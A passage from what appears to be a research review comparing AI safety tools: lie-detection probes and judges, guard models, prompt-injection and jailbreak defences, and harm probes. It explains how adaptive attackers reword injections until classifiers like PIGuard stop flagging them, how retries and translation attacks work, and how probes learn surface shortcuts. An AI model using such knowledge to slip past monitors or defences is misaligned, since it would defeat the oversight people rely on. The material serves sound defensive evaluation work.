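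The judges seem to have used their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. This works because models train on much of the same text, but it doesn't help detect a lie about something only the suspect knows, such as a hidden goal. A leaderboard built from factual lies can therefore rank judges above probes while providing little evidence about which would better detect that kind of lie. The comparison also isn't clean, because EleutherAI's white-box entry was mostly its black-box method with extra signals added.

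### A change of metric during the contest

For the first three weeks, the public leaderboards ranked entries by balanced accuracy, calculated from their yes-or-no verdicts. They then switched to AUROC. Cadenza Labs had announced before the competition began that AUROC would decide the final ranking.

Averaged over both validation sets, the baselines rank in almost the same order by balanced accuracy as by AUROC. Only the follow-up probe and the probe on the answer swap places. The follow-up probe scores higher in balanced accuracy (0.555 to 0.538) and lower in AUROC (0.632 to 0.644). On Notus alone, the Did-You-Lie probe ranks first by AUROC but fifth by balanced accuracy, so its apparent rise disappears under balanced accuracy.

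Badly placed thresholds, which also limited the performance of probes in earlier studies, account for much of the difference. On Qwen's lies in Iris, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500, the same as a detector that gives every transcript the same verdict. A team without labelled examples couldn't reset the threshold, so balanced accuracy is the more realistic measure for that team.

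### A battery of 28 distributions

Two versions of a detector near the top of the leaderboard could score within a few thousandths of each other and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. With the final test hidden, EleutherAI stopped relying on the public scores to choose between its own methods and built a second test, called the gauntlet. It has 6,168 rows in 28 distributions, which include factual lies, denied knowledge, secret keeping, sandbagging, concealment by AI agents and ordinary hallucinations. Some came from existing collections, such as Liars' Bench and the data of Cooney and colleagues, and EleutherAI wrote others to vary the form of a lie while keeping everything else fixed.

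The probes gave the clearest result. During the contest, the team trained more than ten linear probes, mostly on the organisers' development data. Probes that looked promising on that data repeatedly scored at or below chance on the leaderboard. After the contest, the team ran the five probes it still had on the wider battery. Each did very well on some distributions but scored significantly below chance on at least one.

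One significant inversion per probe is weaker evidence than it may seem. Five probes on 28 distributions make 140 comparisons, and even if the probes carried no information, three or four would fall significantly below chance at the usual 5% level. The distributions are also small, averaging about 220 rows, so the standard error at chance would be 0.039 with equal numbers of lies and honest answers. But the Did-You-Lie probe's score of 0.338 on Gemma can't plausibly be luck, and neither can the strong inversions on denied knowledge in Liars' Bench.

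A probe can invert, labeling lies as truth and truth as lies, when it has learned a concept that merely accompanies lying in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three datasets in which the usual link between truth and such a concept is reversed. It concludes that current probes are far from reliable and that training data should break this link.

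EleutherAI kept one linear probe in its final white-box entry but used it only when the transcript contained tool use and the judge had found no factual claim to check. In hindsight, the team would have tried using several narrow probes, such as one for very short replies and one for changes of mind, to route each transcript to a suitable detector.

### The hidden test sets

EleutherAI wrote its account before the organisers announced the final places. Al Zami and colleagues later compared their detectors with the 30 published entries on the hidden data. They report the best score on each set but don't name the team that achieved it. They describe the winning white-box method as one that scores the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. EleutherAI's entry had a component of this sort, but that isn't enough to identify the winner. It remains unclear whether SAIN stayed ahead of EleutherAI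 on the hidden data.

Scores were lower on the hidden sets. Al Zami and colleagues could run their detectors on eight of the ten, and the top entry averaged 0.868 across those eight, compared with about 0.97 at the top of the public white-box leaderboard. Difficulty varied as much among the hidden sets as it had between Iris and Notus. The best white-box score was 0.992 on one set about concealing the user's gender and 0.610 on a set based on the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower.

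For the detectors of Al Zami and colleagues, the order on Liars' Bench did not carry over. On that benchmark's lies from Llama, a combination of their persona and knowledge detectors came just ahead of the persona detector alone, and both beat an ordinary probe at the same layer. On the hidden sets the order was exactly reversed:

| Detector | Liars' Bench, Llama | Eight hidden sets | Place among the 30 entries |
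|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and knowledge combined | 0.91 | 0.66 | 16th |
| Persona | 0.90 | 0.71 | 11th |
| Ordinary probe | 0.78 | 0.78 | 5th |

The suspect models changed along with the lies, from Llama to newer Qwen and Gemma models, so the kind of lie may not be the only cause. The rankings also depend on whether the suspect's written reasoning is included. These results leave it out, as the competition's starter code did. When the researchers included it, the persona detector rose to 0.80 and third place, and the combination rose to 0.76 and seventh place.

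Sampling noise also makes the final places uncertain. The 95% interval for the combination's average is 0.63 to 0.68. That is narrow for a lie detector, but so many entries had similar scores that the combination could have placed anywhere from 13th to 20th.

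## Jailbreak defences on familiar prompts, new prompts and adaptive attacks

When a defence blocks one wording, people who want to misuse a model try another, whereas the lies in a test set stay the same however good the detector is. The ranking of jailbreak defences may therefore depend on whether a test uses well-known attack prompts, newly written ones or an attacker who adapts.

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in the usual form of prompt injection someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or other document that an AI agent reads during its work, and the agent follows them. A defence has to stop this without preventing the agent from doing the user's task, so researchers also count completed tasks.

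The main measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that attackers achieve despite it. A goal counts as achieved if any of the allowed attempts succeeds, so the rate depends on the number of attempts, $K$. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the expected rate is

$$\text{ASR}_K = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

A fixed test uses prompts written in advance, usually once each. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns whether an attempt got past the defence and revises the next one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

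### Guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections (800 harmful, 500 harmless) and 145 were new (135 harmful). About half of the new prompts are framed as business or research requests, so their harmful aim is less obvious than in most public prompts.

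A guard model scores a point for blocking a harmful prompt or allowing a harmless one. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranks in brackets. The last column covers the harmless prompts from both sets.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Change in points | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 (1) | 33.8 (5) | −57.2 | 91.2 |
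| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 (2) | 41.5 (4) | −45.6 | 91.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 (3) | 46.9 (3) | −37.9 | 88.0 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 (4) | 27.6 (7) | −38.6 | 94.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 (5) | 24.1 (9) | −40.6 | 89.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 (6) | 51.0 (1) | −9.9 | 64.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 (7) | 29.7 (6) | −27.8 | 95.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 (8) | 49.7 (2) | −6.5 | 65.7 |
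| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 (9) | 24.8 (8) | −26.2 | 97.3 |

The squared rank differences sum to 108, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 108}{9 \times 80} = 0.10$$

Kendall's tau is 0.06, with 19 pairs of models in the same order on both sets and 17 in opposite orders. The published comparison omits the tenth model, a community version of LlamaGuard with the lowest overall accuracy (38.0%). If that model came last on both sets, rho would rise to about 0.35.

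Part of the disagreement comes from the share of harmless prompts, which is 38% in the public set but only 7% in the new one. A program that blocked everything would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new set, where the best guard model scored 51%. The two guard models that scored highest on the new prompts did worst on harmless prompts.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of each model's accuracy on the harmful public prompts alone, assuming that all the models did about equally well on the ten harmless new prompts. With these estimates, the rank correlation (rho) with the new set rises from 0.10 to about 0.57, so the two rankings are more closely related than the original figure suggests. Qwen3Guard still falls from first place on the harmful public prompts, where it blocked about 90%, to fifth on the new set.

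With only 145 new prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. LlamaGuard-3-1B's 17-point lead over Qwen3Guard is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 4-point lead over Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B could easily be due to chance.

The scoring rules also affect Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's ranking. It let through 12.5% of all harmful prompts but correctly flagged only 49.9%. The other 37.6% of replies presumably contained no verdict that the scoring program could read. In 11.1% of its responses, the model answered the prompt like a chat assistant, sometimes writing the harmful content itself. A developer who treated every unreadable reply as a block would stop 87.5% of harmful prompts with this model, compared with 82.0% for Qwen3Guard under the published scoring, but would also block about a third of harmless prompts.

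Qwen3Guard's drop may mean that its developers trained it on the public prompts or on similar ones. Young raises this possibility but says the results can't prove it, since the new prompts also differ in style. Some labels are also debatable. One new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many harmless users might want to know. Testing new prompts written in the same blunt style as the public ones would help show whether the drop comes from memorisation or from harder prompts.

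Testing guard models with different instructions didn't reveal how much their accuracy would drop on new prompts. Qwen3Guard had the largest drop, yet its overall accuracy varied by only 1.0 point across seven instruction templates, the least of the five models tested. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, enough to put it well below or well above LlamaGuard-3-1B depending on the template.

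Where new attacks are likely, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B looks like a better choice than the two models Young suggests, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B. It was statistically level with both on the new prompts, far ahead on the public ones, and much better at allowing harmless requests. Young's two models had the smallest drops between public and new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B had only the fifth smallest, but a model that scores near 60% on the public prompts has less room to fall.

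The best guard also depends on the kind of attack. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested several guards around Llama 3 8B against nine attack methods. GuardReasoner, when used to check requests, had the lowest average attack success rate, 13.5%, but an attack spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 92% of the time. GradientCuff had a slightly higher average, 14.8%, but reduced the multi-turn attack's success rate to 64%, the lowest of any guard tested. A team worried mainly about multi-turn attacks would have reason to prefer GradientCuff.

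### Prompt-injection defences under fixed and adaptive attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks with simulated tools. The fixed test used five families of ready-made injections on 420 cases. The adaptive test used six automated attackers, which could rewrite their injections in response to what the defended agent did.

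The table shows average attack success rates in percent for agents built on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the lowest rate.

| Defence | Method | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier screens incoming text | 3.3 (1) | 33.8 (7) | 2.5 (1) | 18.8 (7) |
| MetaSecAlign | Training to ignore instructions in data | 3.5 (2) | 12.5 (1) | 2.7 (2) | 5.0 (1) |
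| MELON | Comparison with a hidden second run | 3.9 (3) | 20.8 (3) | 4.5 (3) | 14.6 (5) |
| PromptGuard | Classifier screens incoming text | 10.3 (4) | 27.9 (4=) | 4.6 (4) | 13.8 (4) |
| Sandwiching | Reminders placed around incoming text | 17.1 (5) | 16.3 (2) | 6.6 (5) | 7.1 (2) |
| DataSentinel | Check that uses a hidden secret | 23.4 (6) | 27.9 (4=) | 11.9 (7) | 16.7 (6) |
| Spotlighting | Marks incoming text as data | 29.1 (7) | 28.3 (6) | 11.0 (6) | 12.5 (3) |
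| No defence | | 33.3 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 14.2 |

The fixed and adaptive rankings are barely correlated on either model, with a Spearman's rho of about 0.1 on Qwen and −0.1 on Llama. Much of the change comes from PIGuard, which went from first to last on both. Without it, rho rises to about 0.8 on Qwen and 0.5 on Llama.

Adaptive attacks greatly increased success rates against the defences that had scored best on the fixed test. Average success barely changed against undefended agents or those using Spotlighting or Sandwiching. A classifier such as PIGuard is trained to recognise known injections, so an attacker can keep the same goal and reword the text until the classifier no longer flags it. Under adaptive attack, the average success rate on Qwen with PIGuard was no lower than with no defence.

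He and colleagues emphasise each defence's worst rate, which is the success rate of the most effective attack against it. On Qwen, the seven defences' average worst rate rose from 21.7% on the fixed test to 41.8% under adaptive attacks. The three strongest defences on the fixed test had worst rates below 6%, but adaptive attackers raised these to 50.0% for PIGuard, 30.0% for MELON and 25.0% for MetaSecAlign. The ranking by worst rate stayed fairly similar on Qwen, with a rho of about 0.7 and MetaSecAlign first on both tests. On Llama, rho was about −0.45, and PIGuard went from the lowest worst rate (3.1%) to the highest (35.0%).

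The adaptive attacks needed so much computing time that the researchers ran them on only 40 cases per model, chosen because the undefended agent was already vulnerable to simple injections. A rate near 30% on 40 cases has a standard error of about 7 points, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. Some of the reordering may also come from the change of cases, but PIGuard's 30-point increase on Qwen is too large to be sampling noise. The adaptive rates may still be too low, because a real attacker could also use the fixed injections whenever they worked better.

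The fixed test did show that PIGuard made agents less useful. Under fixed attacks on Qwen, agents with PIGuard completed only 33.8% of users' tasks, compared with 44.5% without any defence and 58.5% with MetaSecAlign. A team that considered both task completion and attack success would have picked MetaSecAlign, which was only 0.2 points behind on attack success and was the best of the seven under adaptive attack. The researchers' own new defence, RETA, had even lower average attack success rates on both tests, but on Qwen, agents with RETA completed fewer tasks under adaptive attack than agents with MetaSecAlign (55.8% against 69.2%).

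An earlier paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), also made the case for adaptive testing. It tested published defences against attackers who had large computing budgets and knew exactly how each defence worked. Many of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, according to the summary in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). People often helped create the attacks, which makes the test hard to repeat.

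Ma and colleagues automated a weaker attacker, which doesn't know which defence it faces and learns only whether an injection worked, and tested it against ten defences. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success against PIGuard rose from 0% on the fixed test to 28.0%, so its failure isn't specific to the two small models. Five defences had been almost indistinguishable on the fixed test because nearly all the attacks failed. The adaptive attacker got past four of them but not Progent, which restricts the agent to actions that the user's request calls for and so doesn't have to recognise an injection. Such defences depend on a clear request, and attacks in general succeeded more often when the user told the agent to take its instructions from a document.

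Even a test described as adaptive can be too weak. Ma and colleagues report that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen image-classifier defences that their developers had already put through adaptive tests.

### When the order survives and the protection does not

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested jailbreak defences that need no training. The self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data. The layered defence combines both, then feeds the answer back to the same model in a fresh context without the attacker's message. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, the system replaces it with a refusal.

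The fixed test used one prompt for each of 300 harmful goals. The adaptive attacker was another language model, with up to ten attempts per goal. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
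| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Qwen, the defences rank in the same order on both tests, although the gap between the self-reminder and spotlighting could be due to chance. A buyer who relied on the fixed test would have chosen the best defence but could still have badly overestimated how well it works. If the buyer's limit was a 10% attack success rate, the layered defence would pass on the fixed test, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 45.0% of goals, so none of the options was good enough.

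An unchanged ranking can also hide a change in how much protection a defence gives relative to the harmless prompts it refuses. On Qwen, the layered defence cut successful attacks by 71% on the fixed test but by only 39% under adaptive attack. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 9.6% to 19.6%. Under adaptive attack, the layered defence reduced attack success by 2.9 percentage points for each percentage point it added to this refusal rate, compared with 11.7 points for the self-reminder. Some buyers might therefore prefer the self-reminder, even though it is the weaker defence.

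The order did change on Llama, where the self-reminder and spotlighting were statistically tied on the fixed test but spotlighting failed almost twice as often under adaptive attack. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker with several attempts can get the model to stop treating the message as data, while a plain safety reminder gives the attacker less to argue against.

Repeated attempts can reverse a ranking even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Suppose defence A always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while defence B fails 3% of the time on every request. After one attempt per request, the attacker's expected success rate is 10% against A and 3% against B. After ten, it is still 10% against A but 26% against B. Evaluators can't distinguish these two patterns of failure by running each prompt once.

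Retrying seems to matter more than learning from replies, at least on Qwen. In a sample of 100 goals, the fixed prompts beat the layered defence on 11. An attacker who knew only that each attempt had failed beat it on 41, and one who saw the replies beat it on 48. Developers could therefore estimate much of the extra risk by allowing more attempts, without building a sophisticated attacker.

Most of the layered defence's advantage comes from checking the model's answer. On Qwen's fixed test, the defence's two input measures together let through 18.3% of attacks, hardly better than spotlighting alone, and adding the check reduced this to 9.7%. The check is limited by the model's own judgement of harm, which may be why the defence held up so much better on Llama.

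An earlier version of the defence applied its input measures only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Cascades of probes and judges have the same weakness.

### How scoring can reverse a ranking of attacks

Researchers usually test defences against the attacks with the best reputations, so the ranking of attacks matters too. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attack methods on three small models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier scores the reply for risk. The third method uses a Qwen3 model to judge whether the reply refuses, and how specific and convincing it is.

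Attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 62.7% under the classifier, the highest of the eight methods on both. Under the Qwen3 judge, they had the lowest rate, 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal, but they don't help the attacker. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between keyword matching and the Qwen3 judge is about −0.45.

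The Qwen3 judge isn't a neutral reference, because the same model helped write the prompts for the attack it ranked first and the researchers didn't validate its verdicts against independent human labels. But the translated replies leave little doubt that keyword matching was wrong about the attack it ranked highest. A team that chose its test attacks by keyword matching could pick one that produces hardly any harm, and almost any defence would look good against it.

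Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of another pair of attacks. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rephrases requests succeeded on 64% of them with five separate searches, while an attack based on fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% with one reply. When the rephrasing attack had one search and the fictional attack had five replies, the rates were 16% and 66%. Both the number of replies and the way the rephrasing attack searched changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers didn't repeat the full runs and don't claim statistical significance.

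### Separate scores for baseline safety and robustness

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, gives each system one grade for its answers to plainly worded harmful requests and another for its answers to jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that systems with similar baseline safety can differ greatly in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards. The benchmark compares whole models, but the reasoning applies to defences too.

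The researchers ran 264 harmful requests through eight open-weight models, first in plain wording and then rewritten with known jailbreak methods. The difference in the share of safe answers is the resilience gap:

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe answers}_{\text{plain}} - \text{safe answers}_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

Suppose one system gives unsafe answers to 2% of plain requests and 20% of jailbreaks, and another to 15% and 18%. The first is much safer with ordinary users but slightly worse under attack. The 18-point gap between its two rates, compared with 3 points for the other system, shows that its safety depends heavily on how people word their requests, which a single average would hide.

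Jailbreaks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The biggest increases came in areas where the models had been most reliable. For requests about violent crime, the share rose from 1.56%, the lowest of the eleven categories, to 16.67%. The models almost always refused these requests when they were worded plainly, so jailbreaks had the most refusals to undo there.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or given answers that the automated judge couldn't interpret. A developer can also get a small gap between safety scores with and without attacks by training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading the safety scores alongside measures of capability.

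The automated judge's accuracy is also a problem. On 859 answers with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks, so those error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark. The labelled answers came from only 15 original requests and a different set of models.

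## Detecting a harmful request and predicting a harmful answer

Attack success rates count harmful answers, but developers train many guard models and probes to recognise harmful requests. Li and colleagues, at Fujitsu Research, scored the same tools on both of these safety-relevant tasks. In one example, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declines. A probe trained to detect harmful requests is right to score this case 0.998, and one trained to predict unsafe answers is right to score it 0.069.

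A request detector can do fairly well at predicting answers without knowing anything about them. In one test of Llama, half of the 1,000 prompts were harmful and 49 answers were unsafe. Suppose all 49 followed harmful requests, and a detector gives every harmful request the same high score. It ranks the unsafe answers above the 500 harmless prompts and ties them with the other 451 harmful ones:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{500 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 451}{951} \approx 0.76$$

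The same detector would score a perfect 1 on requests.

### The probe's lead depends on its rival

The main comparison used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests and received only the prompt, even when the task was to predict whether the answer would be harmful. For that task, the guard models received the answer as well. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models.

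| Tool | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, best of three kinds for each model | 0.983 | 0.832 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.965 | 0.831 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.904 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.463 | 0.581 |
| Pool of ShieldGemma, Granite and Qwen3Guard | 0.905 | 0.839 |

A fifth guard model, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.881 on requests, but it can't be scored fairly on answers because it supplied their labels. Among the five single tools, the rank correlation (rho) between requests and answers is 0.7. From requests to answers, the probe drops from first to second and Granite rises from third to first.

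Li and colleagues' original baseline searched each answer for 16 stock refusal phrases. It did worse than guessing on all four models, so the probes' average lead of 0.39 over it is little evidence that they work well.

The probe beats the pool of three guards on requests, 0.98 to 0.90, and roughly ties with it on answers, 0.83 to 0.84. The pool takes the highest of the guards' scores for each case, so one overcautious guard can worsen its results. On requests, the pool does worse than ShieldGemma, one of the three guards, does alone. Much of the probe's lead on requests comes from one model, Gemma, where the pool scored only 0.77. Without Gemma, the lead shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03.

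Against the best single guard for each target, the probe is 0.018 ahead on requests and 0.010 behind on answers. This evidence doesn't establish that the ranking reverses. Li and colleagues picked both the guards and the kind of probe after seeing the test results. They give no confidence interval for the two gaps, but in their comparisons on individual models the 95% interval typically extended about 0.04 either side. Averaging over four models might narrow that to about 0.02, which is still larger than either gap. The results also vary by model. On answers, the probe scores 0.92 against the pool's 0.88 on Qwen3, but 0.84 against 0.90 on Mistral. The results don't show that the tools are equally good either, which would require deciding in advance how small a difference to ignore.

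In a separate test on requests to Qwen3, the probe first appeared to lead a 72-billion-parameter judge by 0.818 because the researchers had read the judge's scores with the scale reversed. The corrected lead was 0.030.

### Training a probe on the answers

In a follow-up, Li and colleagues trained new probes on activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would be unsafe. An answer counted as unsafe if at least three of four judges labeled it unsafe. The table compares these probes with the perfect request detector from the calculation above.

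| Model | Unsafe answers in 1,000 | Perfect request detector (calculated) | Probe trained on answers | Same probe, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 0.76 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 0.76 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B | 174 | 0.80 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

The last column is the most informative because every request in it is harmful. Recognising harmful requests can't help there, so the probe must be using something else that predicts the answer. The earlier probes were therefore weak on answers at least partly because of what they had learned to predict, rather than because of a limitation of probes in general.

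The size of the improvement is less certain, because the follow-up also changed the prompt format, the answers and the labels. When the models received the prompts as plain text rather than in their chat format, the same design scored only 0.808 on Llama and 0.721 on Gemma. Unsafe answers were also scarce, and the 95% interval for Qwen3 runs from 0.807 to 0.947. The follow-up results cover only the new probes, so they don't show whether a guard model would have done better.

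The probes trained on answers may succeed because they read the activations at the last token before the answer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) studied 15 models with Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activations are closer to the average harmful example or the average harmless one. At the end of the user's request, the score was mostly independent of whether that particular model would refuse, but just before the answer it closely followed the model's decision. The probes probably pick up that decision too, which helps them predict the answer but makes them a poor independent check on whether the model should have refused. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a related method that also learns from the harmfulness of the final answer, but reads the activations one step later, after the first generated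 token.

### Checks that a high score needs

Li and colleagues propose eleven checks for probes, including a length control and a shortcut test. Their audit shows why these two checks matter and why the data should also be split by content.

The 1,000 rows contained only 700 different requests, and some of the original experiments split the data by row. The same request could then appear in both the training and test data, so a probe could score higher by memorizing it. The follow-up kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split.

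Length needs a control here too, as it did for hallucinations. In a scenario that changed the model's persona, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, compared with 0.728 for the probe. The probe beat length only on Mistral, with 0.665 against 0.640. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text lengths and the position in the conversation were enough for an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test for prompt-injection probes, without any access to the model.

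A shortcut test rewords the prompts without changing their meaning and checks whether the score drops. Li and colleagues' probes passed, losing 0.7 points of AUROC when the allowed loss was 15. But the test reworded only 820 of 4,000 items, and it didn't change the item numbers in the text around each request, which happened to correlate with the labels. It could not have detected a probe that relied on those numbers. The follow-up gave every item the same number.

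### Trigger words and familiar phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind in *False Sense of Security* (2026, first posted in 2025). Their probes for malicious requests exceeded 98% accuracy when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. When they trained the probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on another, HarmBench, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests.

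Three experiments investigated what the probes had learned:

- A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar data, mostly above 95%. A high score there doesn't require any grasp of harm.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one collection, the accuracy of a probe on Gemma 3 4B fell from 99.0% to 24.4%, meaning that it flagged about three quarters of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same sentences, accuracy recovered to 82.7%, which points to the phrasing as the cause.
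- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

The same language models did much better when asked to classify requests. On Qwen2.5 14B, prompting caught 96.5% of the HarmBench requests, while a probe trained on another collection caught 30.5%. On data like its training set, the probe would have looked at least as good as prompting. The comparison is incomplete, though, because Wang and colleagues didn't report how the prompted models handled the altered sentences or the harmless questions that sound alarming.

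Wang and colleagues regard surface learning as inherent to probing because changing the classifier or the layer made little difference, but changing the training data does make a difference. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, had language models write pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, then reviewed and labelled each pair by hand. Probes trained on ordinary data fell from an AUROC of at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 such pairs, and at their original thresholds they flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests. Probes trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest reached 0.980 to 0.995. Part of this gain may come from wording, since word-based classifiers trained on the pairs reached about 0.955. Kale and Vishwanath added harmless text formatted like an injection to their training data, which cut false alarms on such text from 92–98% to 3–16%.

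The ranking of techniques can also change when they learn surface features of the prompts. Mishra and colleagues found that Latent Guard scored at least 0.998 on familiar prompts, while a classifier based on word counts scored 0.96 to 0.98. On reworded prompts, Latent Guard fell to 0.65, below the word-count classifier at 0.75. A linear probe trained on the same examples scored 0.81 on the reworded prompts, so methods that read activations did not all fail equally.

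### Blunt requests and the ones a model answers

Another surface feature, how openly a request states its aim, affects guard models as well as probes. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, worded 647 harmful requests both bluntly and indirectly. In eight attempts at each, Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each monitor flagged when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

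| Monitor | All blunt requests | All indirect requests | Indirect requests the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 76 | 59 | 55 |
| WildGuard | 99 | 54 | 47 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99 | 40 | 26 |
| Latent Guard | 87 | 44 | 24 |
| Attention probe | 99 | 45 | 22 |
| Linear probe | 94 | 43 | 21 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94 | 15 | 4 |

A team that tested on blunt requests would reject gpt-oss-safeguard, which ranks last on them but first on the indirect requests that the model answers. The rank correlation between these two sets is about −0.1. Most of the change comes from the wording, since the rankings on all indirect requests and on the answered ones are similar (rho = 0.75), with the same monitors in first and second place. In this case, a team could have found the best monitor from request labels alone if it had tested indirect requests, but it would have overestimated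 how many of the answered requests each monitor catches.

### Asking the model to classify before reading it

Prompted judges did well on unfamiliar requests where probes failed, which suggests combining the two. In prompted probing, the developer adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and the probe reads the activations at the end of that instruction. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that this helped GPT-4o on unfamiliar data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried it on three open models and 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks. They trained each probe with one dataset left out and tested it on that dataset. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with a probe without added text.

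| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The malicious-or-benign instruction helped in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well, so the gain can't come from attack-related words in the instruction. This only partly answers Wang and colleagues' objection, because the added text is itself an instruction pattern. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe now recognises harm.

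The two instructions are nearly tied on AUROC but differ greatly at a strict threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the probe on Llama caught 31% of attacks with no added text, 51% with the malicious-or-benign instruction and 22% with the A-or-B instruction. A team that compared the two by AUROC alone could easily choose the A-or-B instruction, which at this threshold catches fewer attacks than adding no text.

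Prompted probing helped most where the original probe was weakest. On Llama, it raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91 on HarmBench but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.94 on one prompt-injection dataset. On Qwen, the original probes already averaged near 0.94, which left little room to improve. Adding text still helped in most cases with probes that combine many tokens, like those built for Gemini, but the best wording varied with the probe's design. The datasets contain chat-style inputs, not long records of agents using tools. Their labels describe the request, so whether prompted probing also helps to predict a harmful answer remains untested.

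## Interpretability and auditing tools scored alone and in use

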